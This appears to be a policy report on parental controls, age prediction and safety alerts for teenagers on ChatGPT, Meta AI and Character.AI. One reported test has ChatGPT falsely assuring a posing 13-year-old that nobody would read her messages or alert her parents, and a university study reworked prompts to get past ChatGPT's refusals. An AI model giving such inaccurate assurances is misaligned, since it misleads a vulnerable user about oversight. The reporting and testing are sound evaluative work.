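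Meta also uses software to find teenagers who claim to be adults. In January 2026, it announced a pause on teenagers' access to AI characters, whether or not a parent supervised their accounts. The pause covered everyone who had given a teenager's birthday and, according to Meta, everyone it suspected of being a teenager based on its age prediction technology.

### How often the estimates are wrong

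OpenAI concedes that age prediction is not perfect, but neither its January post nor its help page gives an error rate. The only public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, cited in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, that the software mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time.

If that figure is right, roughly one minor in eight would have received the adult version. The figure warrants some caution because it reached the public second-hand, it may describe an early version, and OpenAI has said that it keeps refining the software. It also does not measure how often the software mistakes adults for minors.

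That second error could affect many people even at a low rate, since most ChatGPT users are adults. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors. Software that misses 12% of the minors puts 88 of them in the teen version. If it also misclassifies 5% of the 900 adults as minors (an invented figure), it puts 45 adults there too. About a third of the people in the teen version would then be adults. OpenAI could catch more minors by setting the software to classify users as minors on weaker evidence, but it would then misclassify more adults.

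TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults whom the software had tagged as teenagers, some of whom considered it an invasion of privacy to have to prove their age. These complaints show that the error occurs but not how common it is. Adults who lose functions have a reason to complain in public, while few teenagers will complain that ChatGPT has mistaken them for adults.

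The main outside test, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, suggests that ChatGPT can leave teenagers on the adult version. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days. The accounts never moved to the teen version, even when the testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and receives money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of some of the products it reviews.

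The result seems inconsistent with OpenAI's promise to choose the teen version when it is unsure. A user's explicit statement that they are 13 is much stronger evidence of age than the time they log in. OpenAI may have good reasons not to act on a single sentence, since adults joke, write fiction and let their children type. Test accounts may also lack the long history of ordinary use that the software relies on, so the test can't establish an error rate for real teenagers. Still, repeated use and a stated age of 13 didn't trigger the teen version in this test, as parents would expect them to.

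### Teenagers with no linked parent, and logged-out use

When OpenAI introduced parental controls, linking accounts also automatically reduced graphic content, sexual or violent roleplay and some other material on the teenager's account. OpenAI said that, until age prediction was ready, the controls would be the most effective way for parents to get a teenager into its age-appropriate version. Parents who linked accounts therefore did some of the company's work of identifying users under 18.

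Age prediction now largely determines which of OpenAI's rules apply to a user, and OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens* describes parental controls as optional. An OpenAI representative quoted by Fortune said the idea was to make ChatGPT safe "even if you don't use parental controls". This helps teenagers whose parents are absent or uninterested. But age prediction does not find or notify a parent, or unlock any settings. A parent gets control only by linking their account to the teenager's.

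A teenager with no linked parent gets OpenAI's safeguards, break reminders and learning tools. The teenager can also set study hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. Nobody else can set quiet hours for the account, and no parent receives safety notifications from it.

| User of ChatGPT | OpenAI's teen restrictions | What a parent can change |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an age of 13 to 17 and has linked a parent | Apply | The settings on the parental-controls page |
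| Gives an age of 13 to 17 and has no linked parent | Apply | Nothing |
| Claims to be an adult, but the software estimates under 18 | Apply | Nothing without a link |
| Claims to be an adult, and the software agrees | Do not apply | Nothing without a link |
| Uses ChatGPT without logging in | Uncertain | Nothing |

The last row describes a weakness of any control tied to an account. People can use a basic form of ChatGPT without logging in, and OpenAI then has no account to apply a parent's settings to. Age prediction also has little to work with, since its main signals are an account's age and history. OpenAI's general rule of choosing the safer version when information is incomplete would suggest treating all logged-out users as teenagers, but its January post describes applying the protections only to accounts.

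On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age, and how easily a stuck student could get an answer in a logged-out session. A teenager can also get around the controls with a second account or another company's chatbot. Parents who want to limit chatbots in general need controls on the phone or the home network. These can block an app or a site regardless of who is logged in, and a teenager can't cancel them by unlinking a ChatGPT account.

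### How many families use the controls

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many teenagers have linked their accounts to a parent's. Torney and Radesky asked for that number in August 2026. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October, but the figures The Indian Express reported from it cover time and habits. For example, teenagers spent under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours straight. The FTC may have the number, since it asked for such counts in its 2025 orders.

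Earlier experience with social media suggests that take-up will be low. The Washington Post reported in January 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision at the end of 2022. The tools were less than a year old then, and Meta had not yet introduced Teen Accounts, so the figure is a poor guide to Instagram in 2026 and even less useful for ChatGPT. But the reasons for low take-up remain. A parent has to know that the teenager uses the product, know that controls exist, and get the teenager to agree. According to the Pew figures given earlier, about one in five parents of teenage chatbot users don't know that their teenager uses one.

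Torney and Radesky drew a similar lesson from social media, where they think parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Torney had been more encouraging a year earlier, when he called the ChatGPT controls "a good starting point for parents" in a comment that OpenAI included in its launch announcement.

Some invented numbers show how quickly the reach of such controls can shrink. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers use a chatbot and 10% of them link a parent, which makes 100. If 20% of those later unlink, 20 leave and 80 remain, so the controls reach 8% of the teenagers:

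0.10 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.08

Under these assumptions, the company would gain little by making unlinking harder. The controls would still reach only 10% if nobody ever unlinked, but they would reach 16% if twice as many families linked and the same share left. Getting families to link therefore matters more for the total, though the 20 teenagers who left may matter disproportionately if those with something to hide are the most likely to leave.

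The restrictions that OpenAI applies on its own probably reach far more teenagers than parental controls do. Software that misses 12% of minors would still cover 88% of those who log in, eleven times as many as the controls cover in the invented example.

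## What parents can switch off, limit or schedule

Once a teenager accepts the link, the parent's ChatGPT account shows a page of switches for the teenager's account. Most turn off a feature or block the app at certain hours. Meta gives supervising parents fewer switches for its chatbots, and Character.AI gives parents none.

### ChatGPT's original switches

In the launch announcement of September 2025, OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025) (Swedish for "Introducing parental controls"), the company listed five things a linked parent could change, apart from a filter for sensitive content:

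- **Quiet hours:** the parent picks times when the teenager can't use ChatGPT.
- **Voice mode:** turning it off removes spoken conversation and leaves typing.
- **Memory:** turning it off stops ChatGPT from saving details about the teenager and using them in later answers.
- **Image generation:** turning it off stops ChatGPT from making or editing pictures.
- **Model training:** turning it off stops OpenAI from using the teenager's conversations to improve its models.

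Quiet hours are the only control that can shut a teenager out of ChatGPT altogether. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents could still set only one block of time in August 2026. Those who blocked the night therefore had to leave the school day open. By late November OpenAI let parents add several blocks, but it still offered no daily allowance. Parents can choose which hours to block, but they can't give a teenager an hour a day to use at any time.

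Parents may have different reasons for turning off voice than for turning off images. Make Tech Easier's *How to Set up Parental Controls in ChatGPT* recommends switching off voice because a child who talks to the AI may start to see it as a real person, and images because children could make explicit pictures of their classmates. These are the guide's opinions, not research findings. OpenAI's other protections still apply when image generation is on, and a teenager can also grow attached to a chatbot by typing.

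The memory switch addresses the kind of complaint that Megan Garcia made to the Senate about chatbot memory, but parents can only turn memory on or off entirely. They can't let ChatGPT remember that a teenager is studying French but make it forget what he wrote about his ex-girlfriend.

Make Tech Easier also shows separate controls for Sora, OpenAI's video app. One covers Sora's personalised feed, so it affects which videos a teenager sees but not their conversations with ChatGPT. By late November 2026, OpenAI's list of parental settings included none for Sora.

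### What OpenAI added in 2026, and the defaults

By August 2026 OpenAI had added two switches for ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that can run code and visit websites to carry out a task. It later added a switch for Health, which lets teenagers connect health data to ChatGPT. It also gave parents two settings for a tutoring mode. The table shows the defaults listed on OpenAI's help page in late November, except for the sensitive-content filter, which is on by default.

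| Setting | What the parent decides | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet hours | When ChatGPT is unavailable | Off |
| Voice mode | Whether the teenager can talk to ChatGPT | On |
| Image generation | Whether ChatGPT can make and edit pictures | On |
| Saved memories | Whether ChatGPT uses saved details in its answers | On where available, but may be off in some regions |
| Model training | Whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models | On |
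| Health | Whether the teenager can connect health data | On where available |
| Codex network access | Whether code run by ChatGPT Work can connect to online services | On |
| Cloud browser | Whether ChatGPT Work can visit public websites in its built-in browser | On |
| Study Mode | Whether new chats start in the tutoring mode | Off |
| Study Hours | When new chats start in the tutoring mode | Off |

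By default, none of the settings in the table restricts the teenager. Parents who link the accounts and change nothing get the sensitive-content filter and the safety notifications, but they have not restricted any function or blocked any hours. Many families will probably keep these settings, because people tend to leave defaults alone.

The default for model training is the easiest to overlook because it has no visible effect at home. If a fifteen-year-old writes to ChatGPT about her parents' divorce, OpenAI may use the conversation to train its models unless a parent has turned the setting off.

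OpenAI's help pages listed this default as on in June 2026, off at the start of August and on again in November. The company may have changed the default twice, or one version of the page may have been wrong. Parents who care about this setting have to check the switch itself.

The switches for ChatGPT Work cover less than their names suggest. Turning off "Codex network access" affects only the code that ChatGPT Work runs. ChatGPT can still search the web and use plugins, and the cloud browser has its own switch. Even with both switches off, ChatGPT isn't fully offline, because no parental setting covers search.

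The Health switch has a similar limit, because it controls access to a function rather than the content of conversations. When a parent turns it off, ChatGPT disconnects the teenager's data sources and deletes the data it had copied from them, but the teenager can still ask general questions about health. If a mother turns Health off because she doesn't want her daughter discussing her weight with a chatbot, she cuts off the fitness data, but her daughter can still type in her weight and ask whether she should eat less.

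Changes may also take time to work. OpenAI warns that a new setting may apply only to new conversations, so a teenager may be able to keep using a function in an old chat after a parent turns it off.

### Study Mode and Study Hours

Unlike the other switches, Study Mode changes how ChatGPT answers. OpenAI says it uses guiding questions, step-by-step support and checks of what the student knows. A student who asks ChatGPT to solve 3x + 5 = 20 would normally get the answer, x = 5, with the working. In Study Mode, ChatGPT might first ask what the student would do about the 5, then let them try the next step and check that they understood it.

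Since July 2026, linked parents have been able to make new chats start in Study Mode. Study Hours, introduced with ChatGPT for Teens in August, do this at scheduled times, such as weekdays from four to six. Either a parent or a teenager can set the hours, but a teenager can't change a schedule that a linked parent manages.

Both settings affect only how a new chat starts, so they don't keep a teenager in Study Mode until the homework is done. They also don't apply to chats in projects, which group related chats, or in GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT, so a teenager could ask for a quick answer there during Study Hours. Parents can prevent this by setting quiet hours instead, but then ChatGPT can't help with the homework at all.

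OpenAI also uses homework reminders, which are meant to detect when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment and redirect them to Study Mode. Parents can't turn these reminders off in the parental settings, even if they don't mind their child using ChatGPT to draft a cover sheet while working on the essay.

There is little evidence that Study Mode helps students. OpenAI cites research showing that students understand and remember more when they recall and explain material than when they only reread it. It also reports "promising gains" from an early evaluation of tools like Study Mode, but the company was testing its own product, and its launch post gives no figures. The general research makes the method plausible, but it can't show how much teenagers learn when they can get a full answer by opening another chat.

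Of all these settings, Study Mode comes closest to giving parents control over values. It reflects the opinion that good help lets students work out the answer themselves, and parents can choose whether ChatGPT starts from that opinion. But OpenAI designed the method, and parents can only turn it on or off. They can't ask for a full worked example before the questions begin, as some teachers would prefer. Study Mode also doesn't affect moral or religious advice, so a sixteen-year-old who no longer wants to go to church would get the answer OpenAI considers suitable whether or not her parents had turned it on.

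Memory also affects answers, because ChatGPT can use what it has saved about the teenager. A parent can remove this saved information but can't decide what advice ChatGPT bases on it.

### Meta's planned switches and the pause on AI characters

In October 2025 Meta announced two controls for supervising parents. One would turn off all of a teenager's one-on-one chats with AI characters, and the other would block individual characters. Meta planned to introduce the controls early in 2026, starting on Instagram and in English in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia.

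Meta had already limited teenagers to a group of characters on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Parents could have removed a character from this group, such as a football coach, but could not have added one that Meta had left out. Parents would have had to turn the chats off, so the characters would presumably have stayed available to every teenager whose parents did nothing, including all those without supervision.

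Neither switch would have affected the Meta AI assistant, so a teenager could have taken the same personal questions there.

On 23 January 2026 Meta announced that it would close the existing characters to teenagers worldwide in the coming weeks. It said this was because it was building a new version, which would have the promised parental controls. Parents therefore never got the switches planned for the existing characters.

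Meta may have wanted its AI characters out of teenagers' reach before an upcoming trial. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) noted that the company faced trial in Los Angeles the following week over harm to children from its apps. The timing alone can't establish that motive, and Meta could also have had reasons to withdraw the old characters while rebuilding the product.

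Meta called the pause temporary, but the characters do not appear to have come back for teenagers by October 2026. As of July, Meta had not updated its original post to announce their return, although it had updated the post in April on another matter. Coverage of the parental tools it released in October is only about the assistant. Parents don't know how long the pause will last or whether the new version will be on by default.

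### What parents can limit on Meta's apps now

Parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account could already limit total time in the app to as little as 15 minutes a day, and Meta counts time spent talking to its AIs towards that total. Parents can also schedule breaks. According to Meta's guide for parents, a parent's time limit on Facebook locks the teenager out. The default settings for teenagers instead show a reminder to close the app after an hour a day, and another between ten at night and seven in the morning, when Facebook also mutes notifications.

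These limits apply to the whole app, so they give parents only crude control over a chatbot inside it. A mother who has no objection to Instagram but wants her son to spend at most ten minutes a day talking to Meta AI can't set that limit. If she limits Instagram to 15 minutes, he can spend all 15 on the assistant, and he also has less time to see his friends' posts. A parent can block the separate Meta AI app on the phone, but blocking the assistant inside Instagram this way means blocking Instagram too.

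Meta says the number of American teenagers under supervision more than doubled in the year to April 2026. The company gave no totals, so the increase could have started from a very small base.

On 5 October 2026 Meta extended supervision to the Meta AI app. Parents can now move a teenager from the default "13+" setting to Limited Content, which further restricts the teenager's conversations there (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026). They can do this in the app or in Family Center, Meta's site for parents, according to CoRRiENTE's report on the release in Japan, *Meta AIの10代向け保護者機能、日本でも開始* (2026). Infobae's *Padres y tutores ya pueden ver qué temas consultan sus hijos* (2026) describes Limited Content as a stricter alternative to the standard setting, so the assistant stays on when a parent chooses it. The article also lists time limits and scheduled breaks among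 the supervision tools that Meta already offered.

WhatsApp offers parents the same two levels for Meta AI. Playtech's *WhatsApp schimbă regulile pentru adolescenți* reports that the assistant refuses a wider range of requests under Limited Content, and that a PIN chosen by the parent protects the settings. Choosing between the levels gives parents a little control over content, but Meta decides what each level allows.

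A legal settlement may change the time limits more than these tools do. In August 2026, Meta (2026) announced an agreement, subject to court approval, with 52 attorneys general from U.S. states, territories and the District of Columbia. Teenagers in participating places would be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined unless a parent gave them permission to lift the limit. Meta would also block most of both apps from midnight to 6 a.m. by default.

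A ChatGPT account has no blocked hours until a parent sets some. The settlement would reverse that default by imposing a two-hour limit unless a parent agreed to raise or remove it, so teenagers whose parents never open the settings would still have a limit.

The settlement may not cover chatbots, however. Meta's announcement exempts direct messages from the time limit and the night block but doesn't mention AI chats. A conversation with Meta AI looks much like a direct message, so Meta might exempt it too. A teenager could then keep talking to the assistant during the night block.

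### Character.AI's end to open-ended chat

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company limited them to two hours of chat a day until then and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. The company set both the limit and the pace, and parents had no setting to end the chats sooner or to give a child more time to let go of a character.

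Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the decision a "good first step", but she also told Nolan that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had become emotionally dependent on its characters. Lowering the limit in stages may have softened the effect, but every teenager got the same schedule, however attached they were.

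The company said it would give teenagers other ways to be creative, such as making videos, stories and streams with characters. Its Stories format is interactive fiction in which users choose characters and steer the plot by picking from options. Teenagers can still enjoy a favourite character this way, but they have much less opportunity to confide in one because the format allows little free conversation.

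Character.AI has no consent form or supervised mode that would let a parent allow a child to keep chatting. If a shy sixteen-year-old has spent a year writing a fantasy saga with one of the characters, and her mother has read most of it and thinks it has done her good, the daughter must still either stop or pretend to be an adult.

Character.AI could have made an exception for teenagers whose parents gave permission. It would then have had to check that the person agreeing was the parent, and some parents would have agreed without knowing what the characters wrote. The families who sued said they hadn't known. A rule without exceptions is simpler to enforce, but it gives the mother who read the saga no more say than a parent who has never heard of the app.

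### Who sets each function

Seven of ChatGPT's eleven parental settings let a parent control access: quiet hours, voice, images, memory, Health and the two for ChatGPT Work. The training switch governs what OpenAI may do with conversations. Only the two study settings and the sensitive-content filter are meant to affect how ChatGPT answers. Meta's time limits and scheduled breaks also control access, as its switches for AI characters would have.

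The table shows who controlled each function in late 2026 for a teenager with a linked or supervised account. "Developer" means the company has decided for all teenagers and a parent can't change it. "Nobody" means the company offers no such setting.

| Function | ChatGPT | Meta | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours when the teenager can't use the app | Parent | Parent | Nobody |
| Daily time limit | Nobody | Parent, for the whole app | Nobody |
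| Whether a general assistant is available at other times | Developer | Developer | Not offered |
| Open-ended chat with AI characters | Not offered as a separate product | Developer, closed | Developer, closed |
| Parental switches for voice, images and memory | Parent | Nobody | Nobody |
| Tutoring mode for new chats | Parent or teen | Nobody | Nobody |
| Homework reminders | Developer | Nobody | Nobody |

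## What parents can see and when they are alerted

None of the three companies' parental tools lets a parent read a teenager's conversations with a chatbot. Character.AI and Meta give parents a summary of the teenager's activity. OpenAI gives no summary but contacts a linked parent if it concludes that the teenager may be at serious risk.

### Summaries of a teenager's activity

Character.AI's weekly Parental Insights email shows how much time a teenager spends on the app and which characters they use most, according to Bizcommunity's *Meta expands parental controls with teen AI visibility, joining rivals*. It leaves out the conversations, but a character's name can still be informative. A father who sees that his daughter spent six hours with a persona called Jealous Boyfriend has a reason to ask her about it. He would learn much less if the persona were Albert Einstein, because she could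 have talked about physics or about wanting to leave home. The email has mattered less since November 2025, when Character.AI closed open-ended chat to teenagers.

In April 2026, Meta introduced an Insights tab for parents who supervise a teenager on Facebook, Messenger or Instagram. It shows which topics the teenager has raised with Meta AI in that app over the past seven days. Meta gives School, Entertainment, Travel, and Health and Wellbeing as examples. Tapping a topic shows narrower categories, such as fitness, physical health and mental health under Health and Wellbeing. The tab also links to questions that Meta developed with the Cyberbullying Research Center to help parents start a conversation about AI.

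Meta lists a topic even when the assistant didn't answer the question. This is useful because refused questions may be the ones parents most want to know about. But Meta doesn't describe any way to tell refused questions from answered ones, so a parent may see that their teenager asked about mental health without learning whether they got an answer.

On ChatGPT, a linked parent can't see a list of topics or the chat history, or follow the teenager's activity as it happens.

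### What a topic label leaves out

Suppose a fourteen-year-old tells Meta AI that two boys in his class are bullying him and that he feels sick every Sunday night, and asks whether he should tell his parents. The assistant might encourage him to tell them that evening and help him work out how to begin. Or it might reply that he can wait until he feels ready and avoid the boys by eating lunch in the library. In either case, his mother would probably see "Health and Wellbeing" and, under it, "mental health". She might see the same labels if he had been studying for a biology test and asked what serotonin does.

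The labels give her a reason to ask how he is, and he might then tell her the whole story. But they don't show the bullying, his uncertainty about confiding in her, or the assistant's advice. Topic insights are of little help to a parent who wants to know what values a chatbot conveys, because those appear in its advice. Meta might also file the conversation under School, which would give her less reason to ask.

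The table shows what she would learn if her son had the same conversation on each service.

| Service | What the parent would see |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, before November 2025 | Time spent on the app and the character's name, if he used it often |
| Meta AI | A topic and a category |
| ChatGPT | Nothing, unless reviewers found a serious concern about self-harm |

### How OpenAI decides to alert a parent

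OpenAI calls its alerts "safety notifications." The process for self-harm begins with software that looks for signs that a teenager may be considering it. Adam Raine's parents say that OpenAI already had such software when he was using ChatGPT, but that nobody alerted them.

A person reviews what the software flags. At launch, OpenAI described the reviewers as a small team of specially trained people. In August 2026, Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, said that full-time employees review all flagged content before a parent is alerted, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI's employees may therefore read messages that the teenager's parents can't.

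The reviewers then decide whether the case is serious enough. In September 2025 the standard was signs of "acute distress", and by late 2026 it was a "serious self-harm concern". Parents can't tell from either phrase which messages would lead to an alert. For example, it is unclear whether OpenAI would alert a mother whose daughter writes that she sometimes wishes she had never been born. When Engadget asked what kind of conversation about eating disorders would lead to an alert, the company said only that a possibility of "serious self-harm" could. Parents can opt out of the alerts or choose how to receive them, but they can't ask for a lower or higher threshold.

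If the reviewers decide to notify the parent, OpenAI sends the alert by email, text message or push notification. Jonas said the company aims to send it within an hour of the teenager's message. According to OpenAI's help page, the alert may contain a brief description of the type of concern and some resources for support. It never includes the conversation, so a parent might learn that their child may be at risk of self-harm, but not what the child wrote or how ChatGPT answered. OpenAI's support staff can't provide a transcript afterwards.

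When OpenAI launched the alerts, it was still working out when to contact the police or other emergency responders. The one example it gave was an imminent threat to life when it can't reach a parent. It promised to share only the information needed to protect the teenager. Its help page tells parents who think someone is in immediate danger to call the emergency services themselves.

### Alerts about violence and eating disorders

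In July 2026 OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity. It had promised stronger safety measures after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* reports that the suspect had used ChatGPT and that OpenAI had banned the account without telling the authorities. In OpenAI's published example, the parent first gets notice of an important update about the teenager's account and can then open a longer message that names the policy the teenager broke.

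OpenAI says it does not intend these alerts for fiction, gaming, political discussion or general anger, so a fifteen-year-old who writes a murder scene for a horror story shouldn't trigger one. But parents have no way to check how reliably the company distinguishes fiction from real plans.

In August OpenAI added alerts about disordered eating. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Engadget that she favoured them because one of the most effective treatments for teenagers gives their parents an active role. The threshold for sending an alert matters a great deal because disordered eating is common. In a 2023 meta-analysis that Fitzsimmons-Craft cited, 22% of children and adolescents screened positive. If the rate is similar among linked teenagers, an alert for every such case would go to more than one linked family in five.

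By late November, OpenAI was also introducing notices for when ChatGPT ends a conversation or temporarily suspends an account over a serious concern about violence.

| Reason for the alert | Introduced | Do trained reviewers check it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious concern about self-harm | September 2025 | Yes |
| Account ban over violence | July 2026 | The process may differ |
| Disordered eating | August 2026 | Yes |
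| Ended conversation or temporary suspension over violence | Gradually, by late November 2026 | The process may differ |

Some alerts to parents cover only part of ChatGPT. Those about disordered eating apply to ordinary chats but not to ChatGPT Work. Notices about ended conversations and suspensions don't cover ChatGPT Work or voice mode.

In April 2026 Meta said it was developing alerts to tell parents if a teenager tries to talk to Meta AI about suicide or self-harm. Meta had already promised to train its chatbots not to discuss these subjects with teenagers, so an alert based on the attempt could reach a parent even when the assistant declined to discuss them. Meta's April post gives no threshold for these alerts and doesn't mention human review.

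### Why people check the software's flags

Software that is right about most teenagers can still produce mostly false alarms, because few teenagers are in acute distress at any one time. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000,000 teenagers have linked accounts and that 1,000 of them are in acute distress in a given week. The software catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000:

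- True flags: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- False flags: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are correct. If OpenAI sent an alert for every flag, eleven of every twelve families who got one would be frightened by a false alarm. After one or two false alarms, parents might ignore the next alert, and their teenagers might stop writing anything personal to the chatbot.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false flags. Suppose they confirm 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. Parents then get 855 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so roughly four in five alerts are correct. But the reviewers also dismiss 45 true flags, which raises the number of teenagers in distress whose parents aren't alerted from 100 to 145.

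Review also causes delay. At five minutes per flag, 10,890 flags take about 908 hours to review, which is a week's work for 23 full-time people. They would need to work nights and weekends to meet a one-hour target. If too few are on duty, a queue forms with about eleven false flags for every true one.

OpenAI has not published the actual figures for teenagers. In October 2025 it estimated that about 1.2 million ChatGPT users of all ages express suicidal intent each week, according to *Child Safety Through Parental Authority* (Burtell and Thayer, 2026), a policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative American think tank. Josh Golin, director of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that he wanted to know how many chats OpenAI flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. He doubted that the company had hired enough reviewers.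 Jonas has said that OpenAI has the staff to meet the one-hour target.

An alert that arrives a day late can be useless. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* quotes a letter in which experts wrote that the most life-threatening crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours, and that human contact during that time can prevent deaths.

### What independent tests found

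Early tests found delays of about that length. When The Washington Post tested ChatGPT's parental controls in October 2025, soon after their launch, an alert took a long time to reach the parent. Movieguide, a Christian media-review site, reported that alerts sometimes came up to 24 hours after a troubling conversation and sometimes didn't come at all. A newspaper's trial can't show how common long delays are, but Common Sense Media (2025) published a broader assessment that October, and in its tests alerts frequently took more than 24 hours.

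Common Sense Media tested the alerts again in November. Robbie Torney, who leads its AI assessments, told Engadget that the alerts took from 24 to more than 48 hours to arrive. Some never came, even though the testers' messages explicitly mentioned suicide and self-harm.

In another test, no alert came. Nelson (2026), in *ChatGPT Safety Notifications*, describes posing as a 13-year-old on a linked account for several weeks and repeatedly writing that she wanted to end her life. When she asked about alerts, ChatGPT replied that no one would read her messages and contact her parents. Nelson had an interest in the result, because she published the test on the website of BrightCanary, an app that monitors what children type, and recommended the app as an alternative. She also used only one account. Even so, ChatGPT's assurance is a problem, because a teenager who believed it would have good reason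 to feel deceived if their parents then got an alert.

Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin had more success in setting off alerts. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, they used an AI model to write prompts in a child's voice and then reworked them to get past ChatGPT's refusals. People typed the reworked prompts into a child's account while the team watched the linked parent's inbox. Prompts about physical harm, pornography and health sometimes led to an alert, but those about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech and malware never did.

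OpenAI had promised alerts only about self-harm, so those missing alerts weren't malfunctions. The alerts the researchers got about pornography are more surprising. Their alerts also tended to come soon after the session, though the timing varied from day to day. One came four minutes after a question about building a big firecracker, and another twelve minutes after a question about antidepressants. Common Sense Media found much longer delays. Four minutes leaves little time for human review, so OpenAI may not have handled every alert as it described.

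The most extensive test of the alerts is part of the Youth AI Safety Institute's October 2026 assessment. Testers created more than a dozen teen accounts, linked them to parent accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders for five minutes to an hour. Raj reports in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* that no alert arrived within an hour. The institute's wider mental-health testing lasted several weeks and produced four alerts, three about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating. Some came hours or days after the first message describing a crisis. Tom Siegel, the institute's director, said the alerts "hardly triggered at all" in an NPR interview with Chatterjee (2026), in *Report says teen safety features on ChatGPT don't work*.

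OpenAI rejects the findings, saying that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). It had told the institute that alerts start working about three hours after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. If a tester linked two accounts at noon and finished the conversation by 1 p.m., the lack of an alert would not show whether OpenAI can detect a crisis. The institute replied that it had also tested accounts that had been linked for longer, and it stood by its conclusions. Separate results for those accounts would settle much of the dispute.

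TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'* reports that the testers did get alerts on older accounts with weeks of relevant conversations. This may be because OpenAI takes a user's history into account. That would reduce false alarms but could miss a teenager who opens an account in the middle of a crisis.

The institute has conflicting interests. Its funders include the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI checked a draft for factual errors but had no say over the findings. Its parent organisation, Common Sense Media, sponsored Adam's Law, a new California law that will require parental alerts, so evidence that OpenAI's alerts fail supports its case for the law.

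It isn't clear whether the alerts improved between 2025 and 2026, because the testers used different accounts and messages and waited for different lengths of time. Common Sense Media and its institute found long delays in both years, and the 2026 results don't support OpenAI's claim that it can reach parents within an hour. OpenAI could use its own data to show whether the alerts improved. In August, Torney and Radesky asked how long alerts take to reach parents and how often the system misses a case, but the company does not appear to have published either answer.

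### Whether parents should be able to read the conversations

On the day of the Senate hearing in September 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens", as quoted in WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide. Now, they are sounding an alarm*. The company puts safety ahead of privacy only when there is a serious risk. Parents cannot see the rest of a teenager's conversations, even after the accounts are linked.

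The main argument for keeping transcripts private is that teenagers may not ask for help if their parents can read what they write. Cansu Canca, an ethicist at Northeastern University, questioned whether any teenager would choose a chatbot that might report a conversation to their parents, according to Northeastern Global News. She was talking about alerts, but her point applies even more strongly to full transcripts. A sixteen-year-old who thinks she may be pregnant might ask ChatGPT what to do because she isn't ready to tell her mother. If she knew her mother could read the chat, she might ask strangers on a forum or nobody at all.

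Some teenagers would also be in danger if their parents read all their chats. A boy who has told ChatGPT that he is gay could lose his home if his father found out. Alerts carry some of this risk too. Fitzsimmons-Craft accepted that some parents of teenagers with eating disorders are unhelpful or part of the problem, though she still thought involving the family was the best treatment available.

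Most teenagers may mind less than Canca expects, because many told FOSI they would be okay with a parent checking their chatbot history. But teenagers with good reason to fear a parent are probably less likely to be okay with it.

The case for letting parents read the conversations is that they can't judge them otherwise. Burtell and Thayer describe how the parents of J.F., the 17-year-old in the Texas suit against Character.AI, noticed that he had stopped talking and lost twenty pounds. They looked through his phone and found nothing. They discovered his conversations with the chatbot only months later. The Washington Post (2025) tells a similar story about a girl who became quiet and withdrawn around the time she got an iPhone for her eleventh birthday. Her mother suspected the phone and then found the AI chat logs.

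Cases like these show that a caring parent can notice something is wrong and still miss the chatbot's part in it. They don't show how often that happens, since families whose children got harmless or useful advice in private have no reason to sue or talk to a reporter. Anyone writing a rule for everyone has to consider those families too.

Burtell and Thayer want parents to choose how closely they monitor a child. One family might want a weekly summary, while another might want real-time alerts about worrying conversations. OpenAI now sets one alert threshold for everybody, so this would move the decision from the company to parents. It would also let hostile parents choose the closest monitoring.

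They also propose alerts for certain words, including "depression", "anxiety", "sex" and "murder". A student writing an essay on *Macbeth* would set one off. If a tenth of the 1,000,000 teenagers in the invented example used such a word in a week, parents would get alerts about 100,000 teenagers, more than nine times as many as the software flagged before human review. Parents might prefer this to trusting OpenAI's reviewers, but many would soon stop opening the alerts.

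A determined parent can still read a teenager's chats despite OpenAI's rule. The chat history is in the app, so the parent can ask the teenager to hand over the phone, or install monitoring software such as BrightCanary, which offers full transcripts. OpenAI itself doesn't give parents a way to read the conversations routinely from another device, which leaves the teenager some chance to object or to delete a chat first.

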